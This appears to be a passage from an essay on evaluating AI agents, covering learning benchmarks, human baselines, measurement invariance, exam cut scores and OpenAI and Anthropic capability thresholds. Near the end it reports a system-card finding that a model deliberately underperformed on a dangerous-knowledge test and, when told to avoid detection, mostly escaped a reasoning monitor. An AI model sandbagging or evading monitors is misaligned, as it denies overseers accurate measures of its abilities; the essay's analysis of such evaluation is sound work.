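Li and colleagues tested eleven models in a harness called OpenCode. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and mean scores, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. High scores and fast improvement can still occur together, since Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, beat every other agent on all four measures.

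Qwen's gain is only about two points higher than Opus 5.5's, which is weak evidence that Qwen learns better because the difference may be noise. As a control, Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in a simple set-up that kept nothing from one round to the next. Opus 5 couldn't learn between rounds, yet its gain was −5.1, because of chance or because some rounds were harder than others.

The same control shows why a peak score isn't evidence of learning. Without any memory between rounds, Opus 5 had a mean of 36.6 and a peak of 53.4. When an agent's scores vary, the best of five or ten rounds will be well above its average.

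Gain also depends on an agent's starting score, because an agent that starts high has less room to improve. Assuming scores rose steadily, a rough calculation puts the starting scores at about 50 for Opus 5.5 and about 39 for Qwen. On that estimate, Opus 5.5 gained 46% of the points still available to it and Qwen 41%, which reverses their order by points gained. Evaluators who report gains should also report starting scores so that readers can make this comparison.

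Human learning curves have ceilings too. Newell and Rosenbloom's examples include cigar makers who kept getting faster for years, until the speed of their machines limited them. A flat curve can mean that the learner has nothing left to learn, has stopped learning, or has reached the limit of what the test can measure. In ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5 with Schema needed 57% as many actions as people over all the public games, but further improvement would hardly raise its score of 99.2%.

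### The best human record and the average participant

Li and colleagues conclude that top human players outperform the best agents, and suggest that people explore more widely. The best human records peak at 84.3 and the highest agent peak is 81.8, but the two figures are calculated differently.

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. Li and colleagues averaged the top student score from each of the 20 games to get 84.3. That figure may therefore combine scores from many different students, none of whom would have done that well across all 20 games. An agent's peak score, by contrast, is an average over all three of its series, including the weaker ones.

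Picking the highest of 25 scores raises the result a great deal, even if nobody is exceptional. If students' peak scores followed a bell curve around the actual average of 43.6, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 25 students would score about 83 on average. The 81.8 is also a maximum, the score of the best of about 30 combinations of model and method. But each combination played all 20 games three times, so a few lucky rounds make much less difference.

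The human lead disappears when the top students are chosen slightly less selectively. The three best students in each game had an average peak of 79.1, and the five best had 75.1. A fairer test of the best human would choose the strongest students on half of the games and compare them with agents on the other half. For comparing agents with typical people, the average of 43.6 would be fairer, and nearly every agent in the study beat it.

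Selection also affects the evidence about exploration. When their score dropped in one round, the top three students in each game set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, against 22% for agents. Li and colleagues chose these students for their high best scores but used all the agents' series, so the student group is likely to include more people who recovered well than an unselected group would. They present the comparison as a description rather than a test of who is more willing to explore.

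### Whether practice transfers

An agent may improve at a game by learning its rules or by memorising what worked last time. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues changed the characters, menus or layouts between rounds in half the games while keeping the rules the same. They compared the slopes with those from repeating one version of the game ten times.

| Agent | Slope, same version | Slope, changing versions |
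|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 had the steepest slope of these four when the game stayed the same, but its slope fell by more than half when the details changed. Opus 5 kept most of its slope, and Qwen's rose slightly. Anyone who tested only repeated versions would have picked Sonnet 5 as the best learner.

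The transcripts help explain such drops. In one game, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes are unknown. In several rounds, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the menu kept changing and the king had rejected dishes in that position before. In one of its series, Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, worked out that sourness made no difference, and then tested saltiness.

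Notes can worsen an agent's performance if they contain a wrong rule. In a game about combining gems, Opus 5 used a method that turns each round into advice for the next. After one failed combination, the advice was to avoid a whole class of combinations, including one that would have worked. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier rounds worked at least as well as every method of summarising it, but with Opus 5 some of the summaries worked better than the full record.

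*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether instructions written from one example of a task help with other examples of it. A model sees one example of a task, such as filling in a court form, and writes instructions for the task. A separate agent, always running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then uses the instructions on that example and on new ones. The benchmark has 20 tasks, with 100 examples in all.

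The agent succeeded 10% of the time without instructions and 74.5% of the time with instructions written by people. With instructions written by models, it succeeded between 27% and 31% of the time on average, depending on how the models produced them. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent usually failed without instructions and that an agent could complete with the human-written ones, so the gap between 10% and 74.5% would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

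The models' instructions worked about as well on new examples as on the original one, so what the models learned did transfer, but it left out too much of what the task required. Adding examples didn't fix this. In a small test on office tasks, success fell from 57% with one example to 28% with five, apparently because the instructions became more general and less useful.

Practice with feedback had mixed results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised its instructions for the office tasks without outside help, success rose once and then fell sharply. When it could question a "teacher", another model with access to the human-written instructions, success kept rising over four rounds. This fits Ryle's view that training requires criticism from someone who knows the craft. But the teacher could pass on parts of the answer, and across all the tasks and models, those with a teacher did slightly worse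 than those that revised alone.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience with some tasks helps an agent with different tasks in the same field. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance, arranged from easy to hard. Because later tasks are harder, an agent's scores might fall even while it is learning. Guan and colleagues therefore compared each agent with the same agent starting afresh on every task.

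Agents that carried their experience forward did better in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average improvement was 0.078, from about 0.46. These figures leave out tasks on which either version of the agent gave no valid answer. With those tasks included, experience helped in 13 combinations.

The agents could also write reusable instructions for themselves, but this did not improve their scores on average. In a smaller comparison of two models in three fields, agents that started from scratch scored 0.469. Those that kept their earlier work and the feedback on it scored 0.585, and those that also maintained a library of these instructions scored 0.582. The library tended to help when answers had to be exact and to hurt on open-ended questions.

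Some of the improvement may come from learning the required wording of answers. Feedback teaches an agent this wording as well as medicine, and both raise its score under exact-match grading. GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.32 to 0.86 on healthcare questions that require an exact answer, but only from 0.40 to 0.52 on open-ended ones. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same average without experience but gained 0.098 and 0.058 respectively, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain why some models gained more than others.

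### Keeping the tasks unfamiliar

A test of learning works only while its rules are new to the learner. ARC Prize keeps 110 of its 135 games private, but developers can still train models on invented games of the same kind. Such training would make models better at learning these games without making them better learners in general. It may explain part of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, but the scores alone can't show whether it does.

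GPT-6 Astra also learns from experience on unfamiliar games outside ARC-AGI-3. On Learn2Play Bench, it gained 23.8 points between its early and late rounds, though its average peak of 76.2 was well short of the best possible scores. If later models start to score highly on these games in the first round, before they have had much chance to discover the rules, they will most likely have already seen the games or close copies.

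An evaluator could test learning on the pipeline with repairs at a series of shops. The tills would all write dates in the same unusual way, but the files, column names and products would differ. One group of agents would keep notes between repairs, while a control group would start afresh each time. If the agents with notes do better than the control group at shops they haven't seen, they have learned something about the tills, but if they do better only when a shop is repeated, they have memorised a repair.

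## Where model scores and human scores mean different things

Suppose a trainee engineer makes four sound repairs in ten attempts. If one of them fixed a hard fault, she can probably fix easier ones and read a log file, even though nobody tested her on those. Her score predicts these other abilities because such skills tend to come together in people. An AI agent that makes the same four repairs may have a very different set of skills.

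### The order of difficulty

The sociologist Louis Guttman described the ideal case in the 1940s, a perfect scale on which anyone who passes one task also passes every easier one. We could then tell from a score of seven out of ten exactly which seven tasks a person passed. Real people fit this only roughly. Jo and Wilson describe tutoring software that relies on a similar idea. The software arranges skills in a network of prerequisites, and when a pupil solves an advanced exercise, it raises its estimate of the probability that she also has the simpler skills.

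Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this order holds for models. They gave 32 models from 2020 to 2023 five kinds of question: sums, anagrams, geography, science and practical changes to a text, such as shortening the talks in an agenda. They rated each question's difficulty using people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail it.

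The models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But almost no range of questions was easy enough for the models to answer without mistakes. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% correct at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, although in science it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. The paper says that models that can add 50-digit numbers may still fail when someone writes "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed with "3913 + 92 =".

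These models are old, and none of them used tools or reasoned at length before answering. The ratings also reflect what mostly non-expert people expected, which may differ from how often people actually fail. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but describe them as anecdotes.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour time horizon, but it showed some of the same unevenness when it failed some attempts at METR's shortest tasks. Experts also make careless mistakes, and METR's task lengths leave out people's failed attempts, so they can't be used to tell whether Opus 4.6 slips more often than an engineer would.

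Part of the explanation may be that a task can make different demands on a model than on a person. Longer anagrams are harder for people, but a model reads text in tokens, which often contain several letters, so even a short anagram may be awkward for it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that models also do better when the correct answer is a common string of text. A person doing a sum has no such advantage when the answer is a familiar number.

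### A profile instead of a grade

If a model's abilities are uneven, an evaluator can report several of them. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents rubrics for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

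A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, using only questions where no other demand is higher. Because the levels come from the rubrics, adding harder questions or other models to the test should hardly change the result. An invented example for the broken pipeline shows how to compare abilities with demands:

| | Agent's ability | Demand of repairing the dates | Demand of removing the duplicates |
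|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge of computing | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowing what it doesn't know | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The agent will probably repair the dates but miss the duplicates, because it won't check for a second fault. Comparing averages would predict that it removes the duplicates, since its average ability is 3.7 and the average demand of that task is 3.3. But its extra knowledge of computing doesn't make up for the missing check.

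Zhou and colleagues use profiles to explain why a small version of DeepSeek-R1 got very different scores on four tests of "reasoning". It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of simple math problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 61.8% on the easier part and 13.3% on the hard part. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. This was slightly lower than its score on the easier part of OlymMATH, even though GPQA demands less reasoning, because GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

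The profiles of 15 models show a similar split. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, whereas models that reason at length did better on logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. A developer can therefore improve one group of abilities more than the other.

On each scale, success fell as the demand rose, which is further evidence that the order of difficulty holds on average. It fell steeply for attention and gently for knowledge of the social sciences, so success on a hard social science question is weaker evidence that the model will answer an easier one. The small DeepSeek model failed even some simple questions. It got almost one in ten GSM8K problems wrong, although its reasoning abilities were all above 4 and a typical GSM8K problem makes reasoning demands of 2 or less. Faulty questions may account for some of those errors.

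To test whether the scales predict performance, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model that used a question's demand ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones.

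These results support the demand ratings more directly than the profiles, because the programs learned from each model's individual successes and failures rather than its 18 ability scores. Prediction may not need all 18 scales, since a preprint of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), reports comparable accuracy with only six. The test also had few very hard questions and no long tasks for agents, so it isn't yet clear how well profiles would predict a model's success at repairing a pipeline.

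Rating the demands can also check what a benchmark measures. Zhou and colleagues looked for a wide range of demand levels on the abilities each benchmark claims to test and low levels on the others. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions varied most usefully in how much attention it takes to find the right details in a patient's notes.

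### Measurement invariance

Comparing people with models requires a further assumption, that each item in a test relates to the ability in the same way in both groups. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues give a standard definition from 1993:

F(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = F(*X* | *ξ*)

Here *F* is the distribution of results, *X* is the result on an item, *ξ* is the ability and *g* is the group. Once we know a test-taker's ability, also knowing whether it is a human or a model should not help us predict its result on the item.

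Suppose finding duplicates has a difficulty of 0 for trainees and 2 for agents on the scale of the Rasch model. A trainee with an ability of 1 will find them 73% of the time, but an agent with the same ability will find them only 27% of the time. If the two have the same total score, the agent must be making up the difference on other items, so the total doesn't show a weakness that matters to the finance department.

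Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they compare patterns of answers. In confirmatory factor analysis, they fit an equation like this one to each group's answers:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

The loading *λ* is how strongly the answer depends on the ability or trait. The intercept *α* is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, and *ε* is noise. If the loadings differ between groups, the item reflects the trait more strongly in one group, or may reflect something else. If the loadings match but the intercepts differ, the item is easier for one group at the same level of ability, so comparing the groups' averages is misleading.

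This method needs many test-takers from each group, and it isn't clear what a representative sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals. Some researchers therefore treat repeated answers from one model as a population, although a hundred runs of GPT-4 are hardly comparable to a hundred people.

Invariance can fail between models too. A developer who trains a model on legal questions can raise its average on a broad test that contains many such questions. The legal questions then measure that model's general ability less well than they measure the general ability of a model without the training.

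### Human tests given to models

Most attempts to check invariance have used personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard 60-item questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. One item asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should measure open-mindedness. In people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). In GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%.

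The experiment is limited because it used a single model from 2023, GPT-4, and the researchers had to drop 18 items on which the model never varied its answer. They report that other ways of creating variation, such as asking the model to play different characters, didn't produce invariance either.

A model can get a normal-looking score on a personality questionnaire without having a personality. These questionnaires reverse some items, so agreeing with "is talkative" raises the extraversion score and agreeing with "tends to be quiet" lowers it. If half the items are reversed and a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything, its reversed answers count as 2 and its average is 3. That is within the range of 2.89 to 3.66 that Sühr and colleagues give for people's averages across the five traits.

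Other studies have found similar problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews work in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and in which models gave more socially desirable answers once they had seen enough items to detect a test. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compared answers in eight languages. On 43 of 112 measures, scores in other languages differed from English scores by 5% to about 20%.

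A test could still be useful if its scores predicted behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and were sometimes negatively correlated with it.

These results show that a plausible score is no evidence that a test works. They don't show that tests of skill fail in the same way, because describing oneself is very different from repairing a pipeline. For skill, Sühr and colleagues use the example of professional exams. Researchers have tested language models on the American bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. Clients can reasonably assume that a person who passes won't invent a court case, although the exam hardly tests this. A model's score doesn't justify that assumption. A federal judge in Wyoming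 sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated.

### The stages from novice to expert

Another way to compare a model with people is to ask which stage of learning it has reached. *Mind over Machine* (1986), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, sets out five stages of skill.

| Stage | How the person works | Example |
|---|---|---|
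| Novice | Follows fixed rules whatever the situation | Restarts the program after every error |
| Advanced beginner | Also recognises features met before | Remembers what this error message meant last time |
| Competent | Chooses a goal and plans how to reach it | Decides to repair the dates before checking the totals |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Notices that the totals look high and reasons about why |
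| Expert | Sees what matters and usually what to do about it | Goes straight to the loading program |

The Dreyfuses argued that the rule-following programs of their time could not get beyond competence, because experts no longer work by rules. That argument doesn't fit language models well, because they learn largely from examples and often answer without working through explicit steps, which looks like how experts work. Models that reason at length seem closer to a competent engineer working from a plan.

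But the stages describe how a person works, and a score doesn't show this. In one attempt, the same agent may also go straight to an obscure fault, as an expert would, and then restart a program pointlessly, as a novice would. A person goes through the earlier stages to reach the later ones, so an expert can usually be trusted with a novice's tasks. A model's training doesn't have to follow that order, so a model that can do an expert's tasks may still fail at a novice's.

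An evaluator can still borrow a test from the Dreyfus account by giving the agent a rule that is wrong for the case at hand. If the manual says to delete identical rows, a novice will delete them, while an expert will see that some may record separate sales. But an agent that obeys the manual may have recognised the problem and followed the rule anyway because it was trained to follow instructions, so the evaluator should also ask it whether the rule could cause harm.

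The stages are an uncertain standard. The brothers based them on descriptions of how people learn activities such as driving, flying and chess, and gave no scale for measuring where one ends and the next begins.

### Performance and competence

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about her language, from performance, what she says. A tired speaker may muddle a sentence even though she knows the grammar perfectly. Test scores measure performance, but evaluators usually want to know about competence.

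A model's score can be too low for reasons that have little to do with skill. Banwait's agent struggled with a game board presented as numbers and did much better with a picture of the same board. Prompt wording can matter as much, as the sum with 3913 shows. Models may also refuse to answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites refusal rates of nearly 30% on standard psychological scales, and a light role-playing prompt in *AIPsychoBench* made models answer more often.

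A score can also overstate a model's skill. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), a conceptual paper by authors at an AI company, lists several ways a model can reach a correct answer, including sound reasoning, a memorised pattern and coincidence. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to allow for memorisation with a scale for how unusual a question is, since a model has probably seen common questions during training. An evaluator can also expose memorised answers by changing a task's details, as Li and colleagues did with their games.

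People's scores have similar faults. Fatigue, nerves and lack of motivation can lower them, and a candidate who has seen the questions beforehand can score higher than her skill warrants. Models show something like fatigue when they become less accurate in long conversations.

A model recovers completely when the evaluator clears its context, while a tired person does not recover so easily. The model also forgets the task, so the evaluator can give it the same broken pipeline ten times. A trainee would remember the answer after her first success, so she would need ten different pipelines, and the evaluator couldn't measure her pass^k on a single one. If each succeeded four times, the trainee would have fixed a range of faults, while the model would have fixed the same fault four times.

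The order of the results also means different things for the trainee and the agent. If the trainee fails six times and then succeeds four times, she has probably learned the job, and her chance on the next pipeline may be well above 40%. An agent that keeps no notes has the same chance on every attempt at the same task. Its four successes are equally likely to fall in any of 210 orders, only one of which puts them all at the end.

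Resetting a model allows some experiments that would be difficult with people. Sühr and colleagues point out that an evaluator can change the order of the answer options and give the same model the same question again. An evaluator can also train every model on the same practice material before the test, so that none has an advantage from knowing the format. If a model then does much better, its earlier score understated what it could readily learn to do.

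Response time is a less reliable sign of effort in models than in people. Jo and Wilson explain that a person who answers slowly is often thinking carefully, whereas a model may be slow because its server is busy. The number of tokens a model uses while reasoning is a better measure of effort, but it also depends on the model's settings.

### Which people set the human level

A claim that an agent works at "human level" also depends on which humans the evaluator chose. In its work on time horizons, METR compared outside contractors with a software project's maintainers, who already knew the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on the same issues.

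Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours, measured in contractors' time. If the same ratio held for every task, its horizon in maintainers' time would be between 7 and 24 minutes, with the same successes and failures. Changing the baseline alone shifts the horizon by between two and four doublings.

The right human baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Contractors are the fairer comparison for general programming skill because an agent, like a contractor, usually starts without knowing the project. A company that wants to know whether the agent can take over from its own staff should compare it with the maintainers. The choice of baseline also matters in Learn2Play Bench, where most agents beat the average student but none matched the best student records.

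Evaluators should say who the people compared with the model were, how well they knew the work, and what time, tools and pay they had. They can then replace "human level", which is too vague for readers to use, with a specific claim such as "as fast as professionals who had never seen the code".

### The case for keeping the comparison

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop measuring models' traits with human tests and to develop tests for AI instead. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. When other researchers rebuilt the test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. But such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and language models have learned from very different experience, so a model that beats people on one test may well lose to them on another.

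This is a good reason to distrust broad claims about human-like ability, but a weaker reason to give up all comparisons with humans. A company deciding whether to give the pipeline to an agent or an engineer has to compare the two. It can give both the same varied set of faults and count the correct totals, without assuming that they share a trait called debugging ability.

How hard people find a task is one of the better predictors of whether a model will succeed at it. On average, models did worse on the questions people found harder across the five kinds that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested, and METR found the same pattern for software tasks that take people longer. Testing people can also reveal faults in the test. If several experienced engineers all fail a repair, the evaluator should check the instructions and the answer key before concluding that the task is hard.

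Human working time is also a unit readers understand. Most people can picture a job that takes an engineer an afternoon more easily than they can interpret an ability score of 4.3. But it can mislead them into assuming that an agent that can do the afternoon's job can also do every ten-minute job, as the engineer probably could. An evaluator can test this by including many short, easy tasks and reporting the failures on them separately.

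## Turning a graded score into a decision

An agent that scores 68 out of 100 for its pipeline repairs is probably better than one that scores 60, but the company still has to decide whether to let it work overnight without an engineer. Similarly, a medical board has to license a surgeon or refuse, and a developer has to release a model or hold it back. There may be options in between, such as letting the surgeon operate under supervision, but someone still has to decide whether she qualifies for that.

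The score is an estimate of how well the agent does the work. The decision also depends on what happens if the estimate is wrong and how much risk people will accept, so two companies could reasonably make opposite decisions about the same score of 68. The cut score is the point on the scale where the decision changes from no to yes. METR chose cut scores when it converted continuous scores to passes and failures.

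### How professions set a cut score

*Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* describes setting a cut score as a complex policy-making process rather than a mathematical technique. According to *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, there is no "gold standard" to check the result against, and the cut score depends on both the method and the judges.

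In the widely used Angoff method, each judge estimates what proportion of barely competent candidates would get each item right. Adding up one judge's estimates gives her cut score, and the panel's cut is the average across judges. Suppose three engineers do this for a test with four pipeline faults:

| Fault | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date format | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
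| Missing file | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Duplicate sales | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mixed time zones | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The average is 2.53, so a candidate must repair three of the four faults. Judge B alone would have asked for two.

Real judges can disagree by more than this. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, a study of Korean nursing exams, the judges' first estimates for one exam had a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points on 36 items. After discussion and practice, only three items in a second exam had a spread that wide. But agreement doesn't make the estimates accurate. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites a study in which discussion brought judges closer to each other but no closer to candidates' actual results. Some of the agreement may come from deference to senior colleagues. *Key challenges for implementing a Canadian-based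 objective structured clinical examination*, which describes an examination in the Middle East, recommends that judges record their opinions before discussion.

A small difference in the cut score can affect many candidates. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* compared two methods on a Korean medical exam with 320 items. A version of the Angoff method gave a cut of 198, and the Hofstee method, in which judges also state what failure rates they would accept, gave 204. That difference, less than 2% of the marks, raised the failure rate from 4.9% to 6.7%. Repeating a method can also change the cut. *Standard setting* found good agreement between Angoff judges but only moderate consistency when they repeated the exercise.

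*Reconsidering the Cut Score* also objects that nobody can realistically estimate how often a barely competent person would answer an item correctly. *Standard setting anchor statements* (Burr, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking instead how important it is for candidates to know the material. This would matter for the pipeline because duplicates are hard to find, so Angoff judges give them low estimates. Those estimates lower the cut, even though the finance department may consider fixing duplicates essential.

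The borderline-group method uses real candidates instead of imagined ones. Examiners score each performance on a checklist and separately give it an overall rating. The cut score is the average checklist score of the candidates rated borderline. If five borderline candidates score 58, 62, 64, 66 and 70, the cut score is 64. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* used residents rated "advanced beginner", also the name of a Dreyfus stage, as its borderline group.

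A related method, borderline regression, fits a line through every candidate's checklist score and overall rating, then reads off the checklist score at the borderline rating. It uses more of the data, but according to *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, it needs many candidates to be reliable. An evaluator of AI systems rarely has many comparable models, but she could use individual attempts instead of models. For example, she could ask engineers to rate a hundred repairs, then average the rubric scores of those they consider barely acceptable.

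A cutoff on the total score lets strong results make up for weak ones. The medical course described in *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* limited this by also requiring students to pass at least 75% of the stations in their skills examination.

### When the score is close to the cut

Suppose the cut is 70 and an agent scores 68 on a test with a standard error of 4. The standard error describes how much the score would vary by chance if the evaluator could repeat the test with similar tasks. The cut is half a standard error above the score (2/4 = 0.5). If the error follows a normal curve and the evaluator knows nothing else about the agent, the chance that its true score is at or above 70 is

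1 − Φ(0.5) ≈ 31%

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Reporting only "fail" would hide this uncertainty.

Other information about the agent can change the figure. Suppose the agent comes from a group whose scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. A standard error of 4 then gives the test a reliability of 0.84, since 10 × √(1 − 0.84) = 4. High scores in such a group are, on average, partly due to luck, so the best estimate of the agent's true score is 60 + 0.84 × 8, or about 66.7. The chance that the true score is at least 70 falls to about 19%.

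The evaluator can halve the standard error to 2 by testing the agent on four times as many similar tasks. If the agent still scored 68, the first calculation would then give 16% instead of 31%.

Adding tasks won't correct the score if the agent is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to do badly. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately missed. These results show that a score can be wrong by far more than its standard error, though they aren't evidence that Astra hid its abilities in other tests.

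### Moving the cut when one error is worse

Licensing an incompetent surgeon is usually worse than making a competent one retake the exam. For a dangerous capability, missing it is usually worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. In both cases, the decision-maker should act if the probability that action is justified exceeds

cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly failing to act)

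If licensing an incompetent surgeon is nine times as bad as refusing a competent one, the board should license only when the chance of competence is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a safe one, the developer should add safeguards when the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. With a standard error of 4 and no other information, these probabilities move the cut by about 5 points:

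| Decision | Probability required | Score required | Decision at 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 50% | 70 | No |
| License a surgeon | 90% | 75.1 | Refuse |
| Add safeguards to a model | 10% | 64.9 | Add them |

The same score, with the same 31% chance of being truly above 70, is too low for a licence and high enough for safeguards.

*How to set the bar* raises its overall pass mark in this way, by adding one standard error. In the example, the pass mark would rise to 74, and someone with that score has an 84% chance of being competent. Setting the mark there implies that wrongly passing someone is about five times as bad as wrongly failing them. Examiners should be able to defend that ratio, even though they may never have chosen it.

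The arithmetic gives every mistake of one kind the same weight, but passing a surgeon slightly below the standard is probably less dangerous than passing one far below it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company first published in 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability in words. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI used four written tests to decide whether Astra had reached this level, each with an "indicative threshold":

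| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four as above the threshold and, as a precaution, treated Astra as High. Astra passed the tacit knowledge threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is reasonable when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

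The tacit knowledge threshold is the score of the experts' most common answers. The other three thresholds are estimates of how an expert at the 80th percentile would score. For the unpublished protocols, OpenAI tested only 12 experts, so the threshold depends heavily on how a few of them scored. A threshold based on experts also doesn't show how much a novice would gain. The novice trial gives reason to doubt that written scores predict this well.

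OpenAI used four tests of prediction and design to assess Critical capability in biology. It based three of the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says they were difficult to set. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI gives no test score at which a model meets either condition.

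On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It based this decision on internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores in the announcement. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent. Like the low cut for safeguards in the example, the "cannot rule out" standard requires action before the evidence is conclusive.

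OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra Critical on 1 September, and the system card gave graded results two days later. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards taking control of a program. OpenAI thinks earlier exposure to the software flaws used in the test may have inflated this score. On a newer internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one.

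The most direct evidence came from attempts on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and tools, but no advice. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours Astra broke into the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

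Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, were less decisive. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This left room for doubt about whether Astra had beaten "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

OpenAI released Astra despite a Critical verdict, with stronger safeguards, and initially limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The system card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no change to the verdict.

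### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons separate help with known weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the tests and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic judges that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. The card's executive summary gives these reasons but no scores or numerical cutoff.

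In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

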